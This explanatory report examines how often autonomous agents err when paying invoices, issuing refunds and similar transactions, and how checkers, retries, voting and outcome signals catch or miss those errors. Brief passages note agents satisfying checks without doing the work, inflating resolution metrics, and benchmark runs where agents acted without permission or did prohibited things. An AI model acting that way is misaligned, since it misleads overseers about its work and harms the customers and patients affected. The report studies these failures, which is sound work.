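# Reliability and error-checking of autonomous agents in high-stakes transactional work

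## Agents that carry out transactions, and the errors nobody sees

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Companies now use agents to issue refunds, pay invoices, place trades, edit ledgers and change live business databases, often with no person approving each change. How far a company can rely on such an agent depends partly on how often it makes mistakes and whether anyone finds them. Mistakes can go unnoticed because a wrong payment that goes through looks much like a right one.

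In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a function, such as one that looks up a supplier or sends a payment. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the program around it runs the tool and returns the result, so the model never accesses the bank directly. The model then reads the result and writes its next request, and the loop continues until it meets a stopping condition. The text of the earlier steps serves as the model's short-term memory.

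In a feedback loop, an agent sees the result of an action and can act again in response. The loop's usefulness depends on the outcome signal, which is any measurement that people treat as evidence of whether an action was right, such as a passed test, a balanced account, a sale, or a complaint. When code fails to run, the error message usually contains much of what the agent needs to try again. But a bank's reply accepting a payment shows only that the payment was valid, not whether the company owed the money.

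### Transactions and the moment of commit

In this section, a transaction is any action that changes a record others rely on, such as a payment, refund, trade, booking or database update. Computing uses the term more narrowly. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) defines a transaction as a transformation of state that happens entirely or not at all (atomicity), has effects that survive failures (durability), and is correct (consistency). Software can enforce atomicity and durability mechanically, but it can enforce correctness only as far as someone has written it down as rules. A payment to the wrong supplier, for example, can still satisfy the rule that debits must equal credits.

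The commit is the moment a change takes effect. Until then a mistake can be fixed by retrying, but afterward it requires a correction or causes a loss. Database researchers faced this problem long before language models. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, a 1990 paper, deals with transactions "committed erroneously": the system found nothing wrong with them, but outside facts later showed that they should not have gone through. The standard recovery methods of the time could not undo them. The paper's remedy is a compensating transaction, a further transaction that makes up for the faulty one, such as a correcting ledger entry. Someone has to notice the error before this remedy can be used.

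Other people and programs may act on a record before anyone notices an error in it. Once the ledger shows an invoice as paid, the treasurer plans the month's cash using the new balance, the accountant counts the expense for tax, and the agent treats any second copy of the invoice as a duplicate. If the record is wrong, these steps may need to be redone even if each was carried out correctly.

### One payment, from invoice to bank statement

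Consider a company whose agent pays 10,000 supplier invoices a month, averaging $2,000 each, or $20 million in all. The company is invented, but agents already handle such sums. According to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*, an agent from the software company Coupa prepared 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in its first five weeks in production. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes the early steps of such work in a commercial product, and the later steps are ordinary bookkeeping. A single payment passes through these stages, and at each of them someone or something could notice a mistake:

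1. **Reading.** The invoice arrives by email as a PDF, and the agent extracts the supplier, amount, date and line items. A simple program can notice lines that do not add up to the total, or an invoice number that has come in before.
2. **Identifying the supplier.** Microsoft's agent can match on a government registration number, on similar names and addresses, or by a model-driven search of past transactions. If it finds no match it stops and asks. If it finds a wrong match and has no doubt about it, nothing stops.
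3. **Matching and coding.** The agent compares the invoice with the purchase order, if there is one, and assigns each line to an account in the ledger. A wrong price shows up against the order. A wrong account code may show up only when a manager reads a budget report.
4. **Approval.** Some companies place an approval gate here, a point at which a change waits for a person to accept it before it commits. This is the last chance to fix a mistake for the price of a retry.
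5. **Commit.** The company sends the payment order and the money moves. A bank will notice an account that does not exist.
6. **Reconciliation.** Someone compares two independent records of the same events, here the ledger and the bank statement, to find differences. The comparison brings out a payment that the bank never made, or made twice, or made for another amount.
7. **Afterwards.** An unpaid supplier complains, or an auditor happens to pick the payment for inspection.

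Microsoft's agent only produces a draft, which a person must approve before anything reaches the ledger. Microsoft also warns that the supplier matches can be wrong.

Suppose, then, that at the second stage the agent picks the wrong one of two suppliers with similar names, and that the invoice has no purchase order. The amount is right. The name and account number on the payment match, so the banks have no reason to object. The ledger and the bank statement both show $2,000 paid to the wrong supplier, and reconciliation finds no difference because both records come from the same wrong instruction. The first useful outcome signal may be a reminder from the unpaid supplier some weeks later. Even the reminder may not reveal the error if an agent also answers reminders, because it will look up the invoice and find it marked as paid.

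### Loud and silent errors

A loud error, such as a rejected payment, raises an alarm at once. A silent error takes effect without any alarm, error message or complaint at the time. The detection delay is the time between an error taking effect and a person or system noticing it.

One wrong digit in a payment order can lead to either a harmless rejection or a completed payment to a stranger. Under section 4-A-207 of New York's Uniform Commercial Code, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Misdescription of Beneficiary*, a payment order to a nonexistent account cannot go through. If the order instead gives one person's name and another person's account number, the receiving bank may rely on the number as long as it does not know of the mismatch, and it has no duty to check. A paying company that proves the stranger had no right to the money can refuse to bear the cost, unless its own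 bank proves that the company had notice that banks might pay by number alone. Whoever bears the cost must then recover the money from the stranger under the law of mistake and restitution. The section covers only mismatches between name and number, so it does not apply when both identify the same wrong supplier.

Whether an error gets reported also depends on who loses money. A supplier who is underpaid has a strong reason to complain, while one who is paid twice has less reason to. A company that counts its errors by counting complaints will therefore find underpayments but miss overpayments.

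Errors also differ in whether they repeat. A random error, such as a misread digit on a smudged scan, happens once. A systematic error repeats on every transaction of a certain kind until someone finds it. Suppose 50 of the month's 10,000 documents are credit notes, which record money the supplier owes the company, and the agent reads them all as invoices. At $2,000 each, it pays out $100,000 that the company does not owe, leaves another $100,000 of credit unclaimed, and does the same the next month. The suppliers gain from the error. However, a person who finds one of these payments can find the rest by searching for credit notes, while finding one misread digit does not help find the next.

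Average success rate doesn't distinguish the two patterns, but pass^k does. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* independent attempts at the same task. An agent that handles nine kinds of invoice perfectly and always fails on a tenth, equally common kind has an average success rate of 90 percent, and its pass^k is also 90 percent for any *k*. An agent with a 90 percent chance of success on every invoice has the same average, but its pass^5 is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 percent.

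A checker is whatever judges a result, whether program code, the same model, another model or a person. Its catch rate is the share of wrong results that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of right results that it flags. If 100 of the 10,000 payments are wrong, a checker with a catch rate of 80 percent and a false alarm rate of 2 percent flags 80 wrong payments and 198 right ones. Somebody has to review all 278, and 20 wrong payments worth $40,000 still go out.

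### Three ways of working

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. The same invoice agent can run with a person approving each change, reviewing changes afterwards, or checking only when a problem is reported.

Approval before commit is the most cautious arrangement and takes the most labour. At one minute per invoice, 10,000 approvals take about 167 hours, roughly a month's full-time work for one person, and a minute is little time to confirm that the supplier is the right one. Feng and colleagues warn of "meaningless rubber stamping" by users who have stopped paying attention. Companies can reduce the labour by approving in bulk. Coupa's agent grouped its 2,395 payments into 14 batches, and a person or a separate system had to approve each release before money moved, so each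 approval covered about 171 payments on average. It is debatable whether that still counts as approving each change.

After-the-fact review lets the work run at full speed, but the errors it finds have already taken effect. Reviewers often check only a sample, so they can miss errors. If 50 of the month's payments are wrong and a reviewer checks 100 at random, the chance of seeing even one wrong payment is about 40 percent. A person can also watch an agent while it works. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for approval of each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how users can instead switch to automatic approval and interrupt when something looks wrong. Interrupting stops the next action but does not undo the ones already committed.

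If nobody checks an agent's work, the company learns of errors only through obvious failures and complaints. Feng and colleagues call the user of a fully autonomous agent an "observer", who can read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch but cannot otherwise control the agent. They warn that simple errors can compound over several steps when no user intervenes.

Commercial products tend to mix these arrangements. *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations* (Bacudo, 2026) describes agents that read invoices, execute payouts, reconcile the results, and ask a person when a decision falls outside preset limits. Grant (2026) reports a pilot in Greater China in which an agent compared suppliers, placed the order and paid, all within defined spending and approval parameters. *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (Bramwell,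 2026) covers a pilot in which agents use suppliers' own websites to pay invoices that have already been approved. Where the limit is set matters a good deal. The example company's payments average $2,000, so no more than a fifth of them can exceed $10,000. If the company required a person only for payments above that amount, at least four in five would go out without one.

### Assistance and automation

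The error rate a company can accept depends partly on whether a person checks the agent's work. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which five researchers sent to a US standards body, distinguishes augmentation, where a person reviews and approves the output before it takes effect, from automation, where the output is the final action. In its example, an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable working alone. The person's review makes up for the assistant's errors, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "reliability backstop".

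Someone who asks a drafting assistant for a letter has to read it in order to use it, and can rewrite a bad paragraph in a minute. A payment goes through whether or not anyone reads it. At a 90 percent success rate, the invoice agent would send 1,000 wrong payments a month, worth $2 million. The Princeton researchers expect autonomous work that could endanger critical infrastructure or public safety to require a success rate of 99.9 to 99.999 percent. Paying invoices has lower stakes, but at those rates the agent would send between ten wrong payments a month and about one every ten months.

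The comparison does not settle the case against automation, because clerks also make mistakes. The fair standard is the error rate of the process the agent replaces, including any checks in that process. A company might also reasonably accept many loud errors, which cost little, in exchange for speed. It is harder to judge whether that trade is worthwhile for silent errors, because the company does not know how many it has.

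### The kinds of evidence

Evidence on these matters comes in several forms, each with a typical weakness. Theory can show how errors accumulate and how many of them checking removes, but the results hold only under certain assumptions. Very often one of these is that errors are independent, which is not true of systematic errors. In controlled experiments, agents work with simulated customers, accounts and databases. The experimenter knows the right answer to every task and so can count silent errors exactly, which no real company can do, but the simulation may leave out the odd documents and changing rules that cause trouble in practice.

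Studies of agents in real use have the opposite problem, because their data is genuine but the researchers see only what the logs contain. Anthropic could not determine whether the financial trades in its data took place, or whether a person later reviewed an agent's work. Incident reports and official inquiries can trace a single failure in detail, from its cause to its cost. They seldom include the number of transactions that went well, which is needed to calculate an error rate, and they omit every error that nobody has found. Accountants, banks and software vendors describe checking practices based on long experience with human mistakes. Their descriptions mostly cover what a control is meant to do, and measurements of how often it catches an agent's errors are much rarer.

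## How checking and retrying makes an unreliable agent reliable

Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right 95 percent of the time, and the job succeeds only if every step is right. A two-step job then succeeds about 90 percent of the time, and a hundred-step job about 0.6 percent of the time (0.95^100). An agent that makes a fifth as many mistakes, getting 99 percent of steps right, still completes only about 37 percent of hundred-step jobs.

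Paying an invoice is a shorter job, but errors compound across its steps in the same way. If each payment takes five steps, such as reading the total, finding the supplier and choosing the account, an agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will get about 77 percent of payments right. The company with 10,000 invoices a month would then have about 2,260 faulty payments. Errors do not compound across invoices, because a mistake on one usually does not affect the next.

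### A checker before the commit

A checker can test the result of each step before anything commits, and the agent can try again whenever the checker flags a result. If the agent makes 10,000 first attempts, 9,500 right and 500 wrong, a checker with a catch rate of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 1 percent flags 450 of the wrong results and 95 of the right ones. It accepts the remaining 50 wrong results and 9,405 right ones, so 99.5 percent of the 9,455 accepted results are right. The agent then retries the 545 flagged attempts. If retries are right as often as first attempts, 99.5 percent of the results accepted in each later round are also right.

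In general, with step success *p*, catch rate *c* and false alarm rate *f*, an attempt is right and accepted with probability p(1 − f), and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)(1 − c). The chance that an accepted step is right is therefore

p(1 − f) / (p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

The average number of attempts per accepted step is one divided by the denominator. The results below are for an agent that is 95 percent reliable per step.

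| Catch rate | False alarm rate | Accepted step is right | All 100 steps right | Attempts for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | – | 95% | 0.6% | 100 |
| 50% | 1% | 97.4% | 7% | 104 |
| 90% | 1% | 99.5% | 59% | 106 |
| 90% | 20% | 99.3% | 52% | 131 |
| 99% | 1% | 99.95% | 95% | 106 |

How much checking and retrying improves reliability depends mostly on the catch rate. A high false alarm rate mainly leads to extra attempts, at least while attempts are inexpensive. On the five-step invoice, the checker with a 90 percent catch rate and a 1 percent false alarm rate would cut faulty payments from about 2,260 a month to about 260.

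Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove the same formula in different notation and extend it to several checks. Each check multiplies the odds of an error by (1 − c)/(1 − f), which is about a tenth for the checker above. A second check divides the odds by about ten again if its misses are independent of the first one's. A checker that flags right and wrong results equally often has a factor of one, so adding more checkers like it doesn't change the odds.

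They also tested the theory on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, using chains of 16 arithmetic steps in which each step needs the previous answer. The model got about 4.9 percent of steps wrong. If errors compound at that rate, 45 percent of unchecked chains should come out right, and 51 of 100 did. In another set of 100 chains, a program checked the result after every four steps and sent the model back to the last good value if the result was wrong. Of these chains, 99 came out right, and each took the equivalent of about 25 model calls. However, the program could work out the correct answer itself, which few checks in an accounts department can do.

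Checking every four steps balances the model calls used for checks against the work wasted by a mistake, which grows as checks become less frequent. When checks take few model calls and errors are rare, the best interval is roughly the square root of the ratio of model calls per check to the error rate. With the values in this experiment, that is about four steps. The agent can go back to the last check only if no step since then has committed.

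### When the agent repeats its mistake

The formula assumes that every retry is a fresh attempt with the same 95 percent chance of success. At the opposite extreme, an agent handles 95 percent of steps perfectly and gives the same wrong answer every time on the other 5 percent. If a checker has a 90 percent chance of catching a wrong answer each time and nothing limits the retries, the agent resubmits the answer until the checker misses it, which takes ten attempts on average. The chance of finishing 100 steps correctly is then back at 0.6 percent.

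In this case fewer retries are better. Wrong answers get through on 0.5 percent of steps if the first rejection sends the step to a person, and on 1.4 percent if the agent has three attempts. These figures assume that the checker misses errors at random, as a language model might if it judges the answer afresh each time. A fixed program gives the same verdict on the same answer, so a wrong answer either passes the first time or is rejected each time the agent repeats it, until something stops the loop.

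Real agents fall between the extremes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed 128 competition mathematics problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solves 27 percent of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer 96 percent of the time. The measured figure is 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. Adding a second model helps less than one might hope, since models tend to fail on the same problems, and checkers share blind spots too. This weakness isn't limited to small, old models. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's error rate also varied sharply from one point in the arithmetic chains to another.

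Retries can make the accepted results worse. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examined model-written programs checked by human-written tests, and found that the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. This is probably because easy tasks pass early, so late acceptances come mostly from tasks the model cannot do. The paper also assigns a penalty to each wrong acceptance and finds that, if the penalty is large enough, the best number of attempts is zero.

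That can easily happen with payments. A checked step that is right 99.5 percent of the time yields about 188 right results for each wrong one. Suppose a whole payment is that reliable, automating it saves $5 of a clerk's time, and a wrong one loses the full $2,000. The company would need 400 right payments for each wrong one to break even against a clerk who made no mistakes.

Retries may work better than the formula predicts, because the formula uses only the checker's verdict, while an error message often gives the reason for the failure. An agent told that an invoice's lines add up to $200 less than the total can recheck those figures, so its second attempt may well be better than its first.

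### Voting at each step

If no checker is available, agreement among several attempts can take its place. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that uses this method. Its task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

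MAKER prompted a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, for one move at a time. Each request contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeated each request until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then went on to the next move. It threw away responses that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong. It completed the puzzle without an error.

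The arithmetic is favourable. In the worst case, where all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer, the right answer wins by a lead of *k* votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Without voting, a model that errs once in a thousand moves has practically no chance of getting through a million moves. Voting until one answer leads by three cuts the chance of a wrong decision to about one in a billion per move, and the model solves the whole puzzle 99.9 percent of the time. With the same voting rule, the agent that is right on 95 percent of steps would complete 100 steps 98.6 percent of the time, using about 333 model calls. With the checker that catches 90 percent of errors, the agent needed only 106 attempts, plus the checks, but completed all 100 steps just 59 percent of the time.

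Voting works only if, on every step, the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one and errors in the votes are independent. Someone must also have already divided the task into small steps, and here the researchers supplied the strategy too. The errors were fairly independent. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong in both. But in the full run, more steps began with two wrong votes than chance would predict, even though discarding suspicious responses reduced the number. One step took 18 votes to decide.

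Voting does not catch systematic errors. If an agent reads every credit note as an invoice, all three votes on a credit note will be to pay it. Voting before each payment would remove many misread digits but would not reduce the $100,000 of wrongly paid credit notes.

### Do failures come at a constant rate?

The 100-step figures assume that a step is equally likely to fail early or late in a job. Ord (2025) suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that real agents behave roughly like this. The research organisation METR had tested agents on 170 tasks, mainly in software and research, and estimated how long each would take a person. Ord found that a constant hazard rate fitted the results reasonably well, meaning that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Under this model, an agent has a half-life, the task length at which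 it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a half-life of 59 minutes. The rule predicts 80 percent success on 19-minute tasks, while METR estimated that the model reached that rate on 15-minute tasks. The rule also implies that a model can reach 99 percent reliability only on tasks a seventieth as long as its half-life, which for this model is less than a minute.

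Ord has since given up the hypothesis. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change over time, and for every model the rate fell as tasks got longer. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026). The result implies that agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life rule predicts, and worse on short ones. Ord also pointed out that two curves that fit the data about equally well differ by a factor of 20 on how long a task can be at 99 percent reliability. Because the data are centred on 50 percent reliability, a company that needs 99 percent cannot use them to determine how long its tasks can be.

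The failure rate may not actually fall during a task. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such curves can arise when each task has a constant failure rate but some tasks are harder than others, and also when the failure rate rises during each task. To test what happens within a task, Zhao gave two open-weight models the same opening steps, either as a complete job or as the first half of a job twice as long. In all four experiments, average accuracy on the shared steps was lower in the longer job. The biggest single cause appeared to be the longer lists of data in the prompt.

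Other recent work also suggests, though not consistently, that long jobs are harder than multiplying step success rates would predict. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 runs by ten models. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 76 percent of short tasks but only 22 percent of tasks about four times as long, where independent failures would predict 33 percent. The paper attributes this to agents' tendency to persist in a mistake once they have made it. Yet the average across all ten models fell only from 76 to 51 percent, a smaller drop than independent failures would predict. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports a failure rate that accelerates over long runs. Multiplying step success rates still gives a useful first estimate, but a company should measure its agent on jobs as long as the ones it will do.

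### The feedback loop hypothesis

The checker formula implies that a mediocre agent with a good checker can beat a much better agent without one. An agent that gets 95 percent of steps right, with a checker that catches 90 percent of its errors, finishes 59 percent of 100-step jobs, while an unchecked agent that gets 99 percent of steps right finishes 37 percent. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, makes a related but broader claim about programming agents in *What's Easy Now?* (May 2026). He argues that, in the long run, tasks with effective feedback will be easy for these agents and tasks without it will be hard, and that the availability of accurate feedback will set the limits of what they can do. He calls this the feedback loop hypothesis.

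Brooker's analogy is an electronic circuit that takes square roots, though neither of its two components can do so alone. An amplifier adjusts its output until its two inputs are equal, and a multiplier squares that output and feeds the result back to one of the inputs. With four volts on the other input, the output settles at two volts (ignoring scale factors), because two squared is four.

If the circuit's multiplier reads 10 percent too high, the output settles at about 1.91 volts, and a better amplifier holds it there more firmly. Likewise, an agent that retries until a check passes will end up with whatever the check accepts, even if the result is wrong.

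Brooker's examples of good feedback are speed benchmarks and the error messages of the programming language Rust. Feedback is poor for software architecture, which people judge by feel, and for programs that run several tasks at once, whose faults may corrupt data silently. He therefore expects that, in the long term, agents will find a database storage engine, which has a precise specification, easier to build than a website that people must enjoy using. Brooker supports this forecast with examples but no measurements. The forecast also concerns programming, where a failed attempt usually wastes a few minutes of computing.

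### Feedback in training and feedback at work

Feedback can also improve an agent before it starts work. During reinforcement learning, a model attempts many practice problems, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, which raises *p* in the formula. Feedback during work doesn't change the model but gives it another chance at the current task, so the value of this feedback depends on *c* and *f*.

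Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Training works best when people agree on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and the score closely tracks quality and can rank solutions as better or worse. Wei notes that AI has solved most popular benchmarks and that nearly all of them are easy to check. This is weaker evidence for the rule than it seems because, as Wei also says, a test that is hard to score would struggle to become popular, and there are few recorded failures on tasks that nobody can score.

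Karpathy's *Verifiability* gives a similar list of requirements for practice environments: the model must be able to start again, make many attempts, and receive an automatic score for each. An agent can start again with a simulated bank account but not with a live one. A company could train an agent on thousands of old invoices for which the company already knows the correct suppliers, and reset the practice ledger after every attempt.

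Those known answers don't cover new invoices. Kim's *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes problems that come with a way to check the answer, such as a programming task with tests, from problems that only resemble others with known answers. Identifying a supplier is often the second kind. Even a very well-trained agent can have no way to tell that it has picked the wrong company on a particular invoice, so a high score in training isn't evidence that the agent will notice its own mistakes at work.

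### Testing the conditions on an invoice

Retries help at work only if the outcome signal is accurate and arrives before the agent moves on. The agent or its software must also be able to trace the signal to one action to identify what to redo, and a failed attempt must have only minor consequences. Some of the signals available to the invoice agent meet these conditions much better than others.

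| Signal | What it measures | When it arrives | What it traces to | Cost of trying again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice lines add up to the total | Consistency of the amounts | At once | Reading the invoice | A model call |
| Price matches the purchase order | Agreement with the order | At once, if there is an order | One invoice line | A model call |
| Bank accepts or rejects the payment | Validity of the payment order | After the company sends it | One payment | Little after a rejection; a second payment after an acceptance |
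| Ledger matches the bank statement | Agreement between the two records | Days or weeks later | Usually one payment | A correction or a second payment |
| Supplier sends a reminder | Whether the supplier has its money | Weeks later | One invoice, but no particular step | A second payment, and recovery of the first |

The first two rows are close to the programmer's situation, and an agent can retry there as many times as it needs to. Neither signal indicates whether the supplier is the right one, and neither does the bank's acceptance. The supplier's reminder does, but it comes far too late for a retry. A signal can also mislead in ways the table leaves out, such as when an agent satisfies the check without doing the work.

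Retrying can be expensive if the check comes after the commit. Suppose each of the month's 10,000 payments is a single step, the agent is right 95 percent of the time, and the checker catches 90 percent of wrong payments but also rejects 1 percent of correct ones. Getting 10,000 accepted results takes about 10,576 attempts. If the check comes before the commit, the 576 rejected attempts only use some computing time. If it comes after the commit and the agent simply tries again, the company makes 576 extra payments, worth about $1.15 million. About 476 of these are wrong payments that the checker caught too late. The other 100 were correct but rejected, so the company pays those suppliers twice.

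## How an outcome signal misleads or arrives too late

When an agent works towards an outcome signal, any fault in the signal becomes a fault in its work. The signal can measure a stand-in for the goal, or only part of an action's effect. It can include results that would have happened anyway and leave out people who never complain. It can also be too noisy to interpret, or come too late. Many signals have more than one of these faults, and the agent can seldom tell, because a misleading number looks the same as a sound one.

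### A stand-in for the goal

A company that uses an agent for customer service wants problems solved, but closed conversations are much easier to count. Fin, a customer-service agent, costs $0.99 per "outcome". One kind of outcome is a resolution, which occurs when the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Twenty-four hours of silence after the agent's last answer count as an "assumed resolution". If a frustrated customer gives up, the conversation therefore counts as resolved unless Fin detects the frustration and hands over to a person. Fin cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help.

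A confirmed resolution is a defensible basis for billing because both sides can verify it, but it is a weaker measure of whether the agent did the right thing. For example, an agent might send a refund to a card that the customer closed last year. The customer says thanks, which counts as a confirmed resolution, and finds out two weeks later that the money never came. If the customer then phones the company instead of reopening the chat, the resolution still counts. An agent built to raise its resolution rate can do so by solving more problems or by making it harder to ask for more help, and the rate does not show which it did. Similarly, a program can pass all its tests and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain it.

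### Part of the effect

A refund can reach the right customer and still break the company's rules, for instance if the agent never checked the customer's identity. Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026) measured how often agents reach the right outcome while breaking rules in *BABA-Bench*. They turned 47 real cases of patient advocacy into simulations in which an agent arranges care with insurers, clinics and suppliers. A program checked each action as the agent took it, testing whether the agent had permission, whether it had evidence for the facts it used, and whether the case prohibited the action.

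Across 14 models and 1,974 runs, agents reached all the required outcomes 921 times, but in 254 of those runs (28 percent) they broke at least one rule. In 164 runs the agent lacked a permission it needed, in 126 it acted or wrote without evidence, and in 88 it did something prohibited, with some overlap. Scoring only by outcome also distorts comparisons between models. Claude Opus 5 achieved the outcomes in 81.6 percent of its runs and Grok 4.6 in 66.0 percent, a gap of about 16 points, but each did so without breaking a rule in 52.5 percent of its runs.

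Other estimates vary widely. On simulated retail and airline tasks, *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) reports hidden violations in about 27 percent of GPT-5's successes and 76 to 78 percent of a Mistral model's. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found violations in 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs that had perfect outcome scores. But 449 of the 723 violations it counted across all the model's runs were cases of writing to the customer and using a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbade but which need not affect the result. The share of successes with violations therefore depends heavily on which rules the researchers count. The 28 percent figure is harder to dismiss, because patients have good reason to care about consent and evidence.

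### Sales that would have happened anyway

Suppose an agent emails every customer whose invoice is about to fall due, and most of them pay within a week. Many would have paid without the email. The effect of the emails is the difference between the payments that came in and those that would have come in anyway, and nobody can observe both for the same customer. A company can estimate the difference by not emailing a randomly chosen group of customers, which is roughly what eBay did with its search advertising.

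*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2014) describes experiments on eBay's search advertising. eBay advertised on more than 100 million keywords and keyword combinations, using algorithms that it updated daily to send bids automatically to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. It paid for each click. Advertisers usually judge such ads by attribution, which credits an ad with the purchases that follow a click, or by a regression of sales on spending. For eBay, a simple regression gave a return on investment of 4,173 percent, or almost $43 back for each dollar spent. A regression that adjusted for differences between regions and dates still gave 1,632 percent.

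In the first experiment, in March 2012, eBay stopped advertising on searches that contained its own name on Yahoo and MSN but continued on Google. A before-and-after comparison suggested that clicks from MSN had fallen by 5.6 percent, but most of that drop was seasonal. With Google's traffic as a control, the loss was only about 0.5 percent, because people who had searched for eBay clicked on the free link instead.

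The second experiment covered all other keywords, such as "used gibson les paul". Google could tell roughly where a user was, so eBay switched off these ads in 68 of 210 US regions for 60 days and left them on in the rest. Blake and colleagues chose the regions partly at random and partly to get two groups whose past sales had moved together. Attributed sales in the regions without ads fell by more than 72 percent, but total sales hardly changed. The ads had been adding an estimated 0.66 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Using public estimates of eBay's revenue and spending, Blake and colleagues put the true return at minus 63 percent, or about 37 cents back on each dollar.

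The ads brought in new users and increased purchases by people who had bought only once or twice in the previous year. But most of the sales attributed to the ads came from frequent buyers, who clicked on an ad but would have made the purchase anyway.

An agent that set its bids by the usual figures would have seen an apparent return of at least $17 on every dollar and had no reason to stop. It would have raised its bids, more regular customers would have arrived through ads, and the credited sales would have risen again. The figures would also have looked precise, since the 95 percent confidence interval around the highest estimate ran from 4,139 to 4,205 percent. The interval around the experimental estimate ran from minus 124 to minus 3 percent. More data of the same kind would have narrowed the first interval without correcting the estimate.

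The experiments measured short-term sales at a company nearly everyone knew, so a new shop might see a better return. Ads on a company's own name are also worth more when rivals bid on it. Rao and Simonov (2018) report in *Firms’ Reactions to Public Information on Business Practices* that a competitor in the top slot takes about 18 percentage points of the clicks. eBay had no such rival and stopped the ads on its own name, which had cost over $50 million a year. After the result became widely known, only 11 percent of firms in a comparable position did the same, and Rao and Simonov found no increase in experimenting. They suggest that marketing managers have little incentive to discover that past spending was wasted, so putting a person in charge does not by itself protect a company from a measure that overstates its results.

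Better statistics have not replaced experiments. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) tried to reproduce the results of 663 Facebook advertising experiments without the control groups, using more than 5,000 facts about each user. Ads raised purchases by a median of 5 percent in the experiments, but the better of the two statistical methods they tested estimated 24 percent.

### People who say nothing

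Customers, like overpaid suppliers, seldom complain about a mistake in their favour. In an invented example, a refund agent handles 10,000 requests, 1,000 of them unjustified. Of the customers it wrongly refuses, 60 percent complain, but nobody complains about receiving a refund they were not owed.

| Agent's behaviour | Wrongly refused | Wrongly paid | All errors | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
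| Careful | 100 | 100 | 200 | 60 |
| Lenient | 20 | 400 | 420 | 12 |
| Pays everyone | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

A manager who judged agents only by complaints would prefer the agent that pays everyone. In practice, some customers who were rightly refused also complain, which makes that agent look even better by comparison.

Drug regulators have the same problem, since doctors and patients report only some of the side effects they see. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of these reports to classify how common a side effect is. The reports can still reveal that a problem exists. A refund company can use complaints the same way, as long as it measures its error rate by other means.

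### Too noisy to read

An unbiased outcome signal can still be too noisy to use. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) works through a typical campaign from a set of 25 advertising experiments. The ads cost 14 cents per person, and a 25 percent return requires each person to spend 35 cents more on average. Average spending over the period is $7, with a standard deviation of $75, because most people buy nothing and a few buy a lot. In an experiment on 200,000 people, a campaign that profitable would fail to show any significant effect 74 percent of the time. With two million people, it would fail about 5 percent of the time. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) reports that the median confidence interval on the return in the 25 experiments was more than 100 percentage points wide, even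 though most of them reached millions of customers. An agent that adjusted its ad spending every day on such evidence would mostly be reacting to random variation in sales.

The difficulty with payments is that errors are rare. If a fraction *p* of payments is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen payments are all right is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives *p* of about 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is close to −3. So after *n* checks without an error, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n* at 95 percent confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, for *n* above 30, to surgeons reporting operations without complications.

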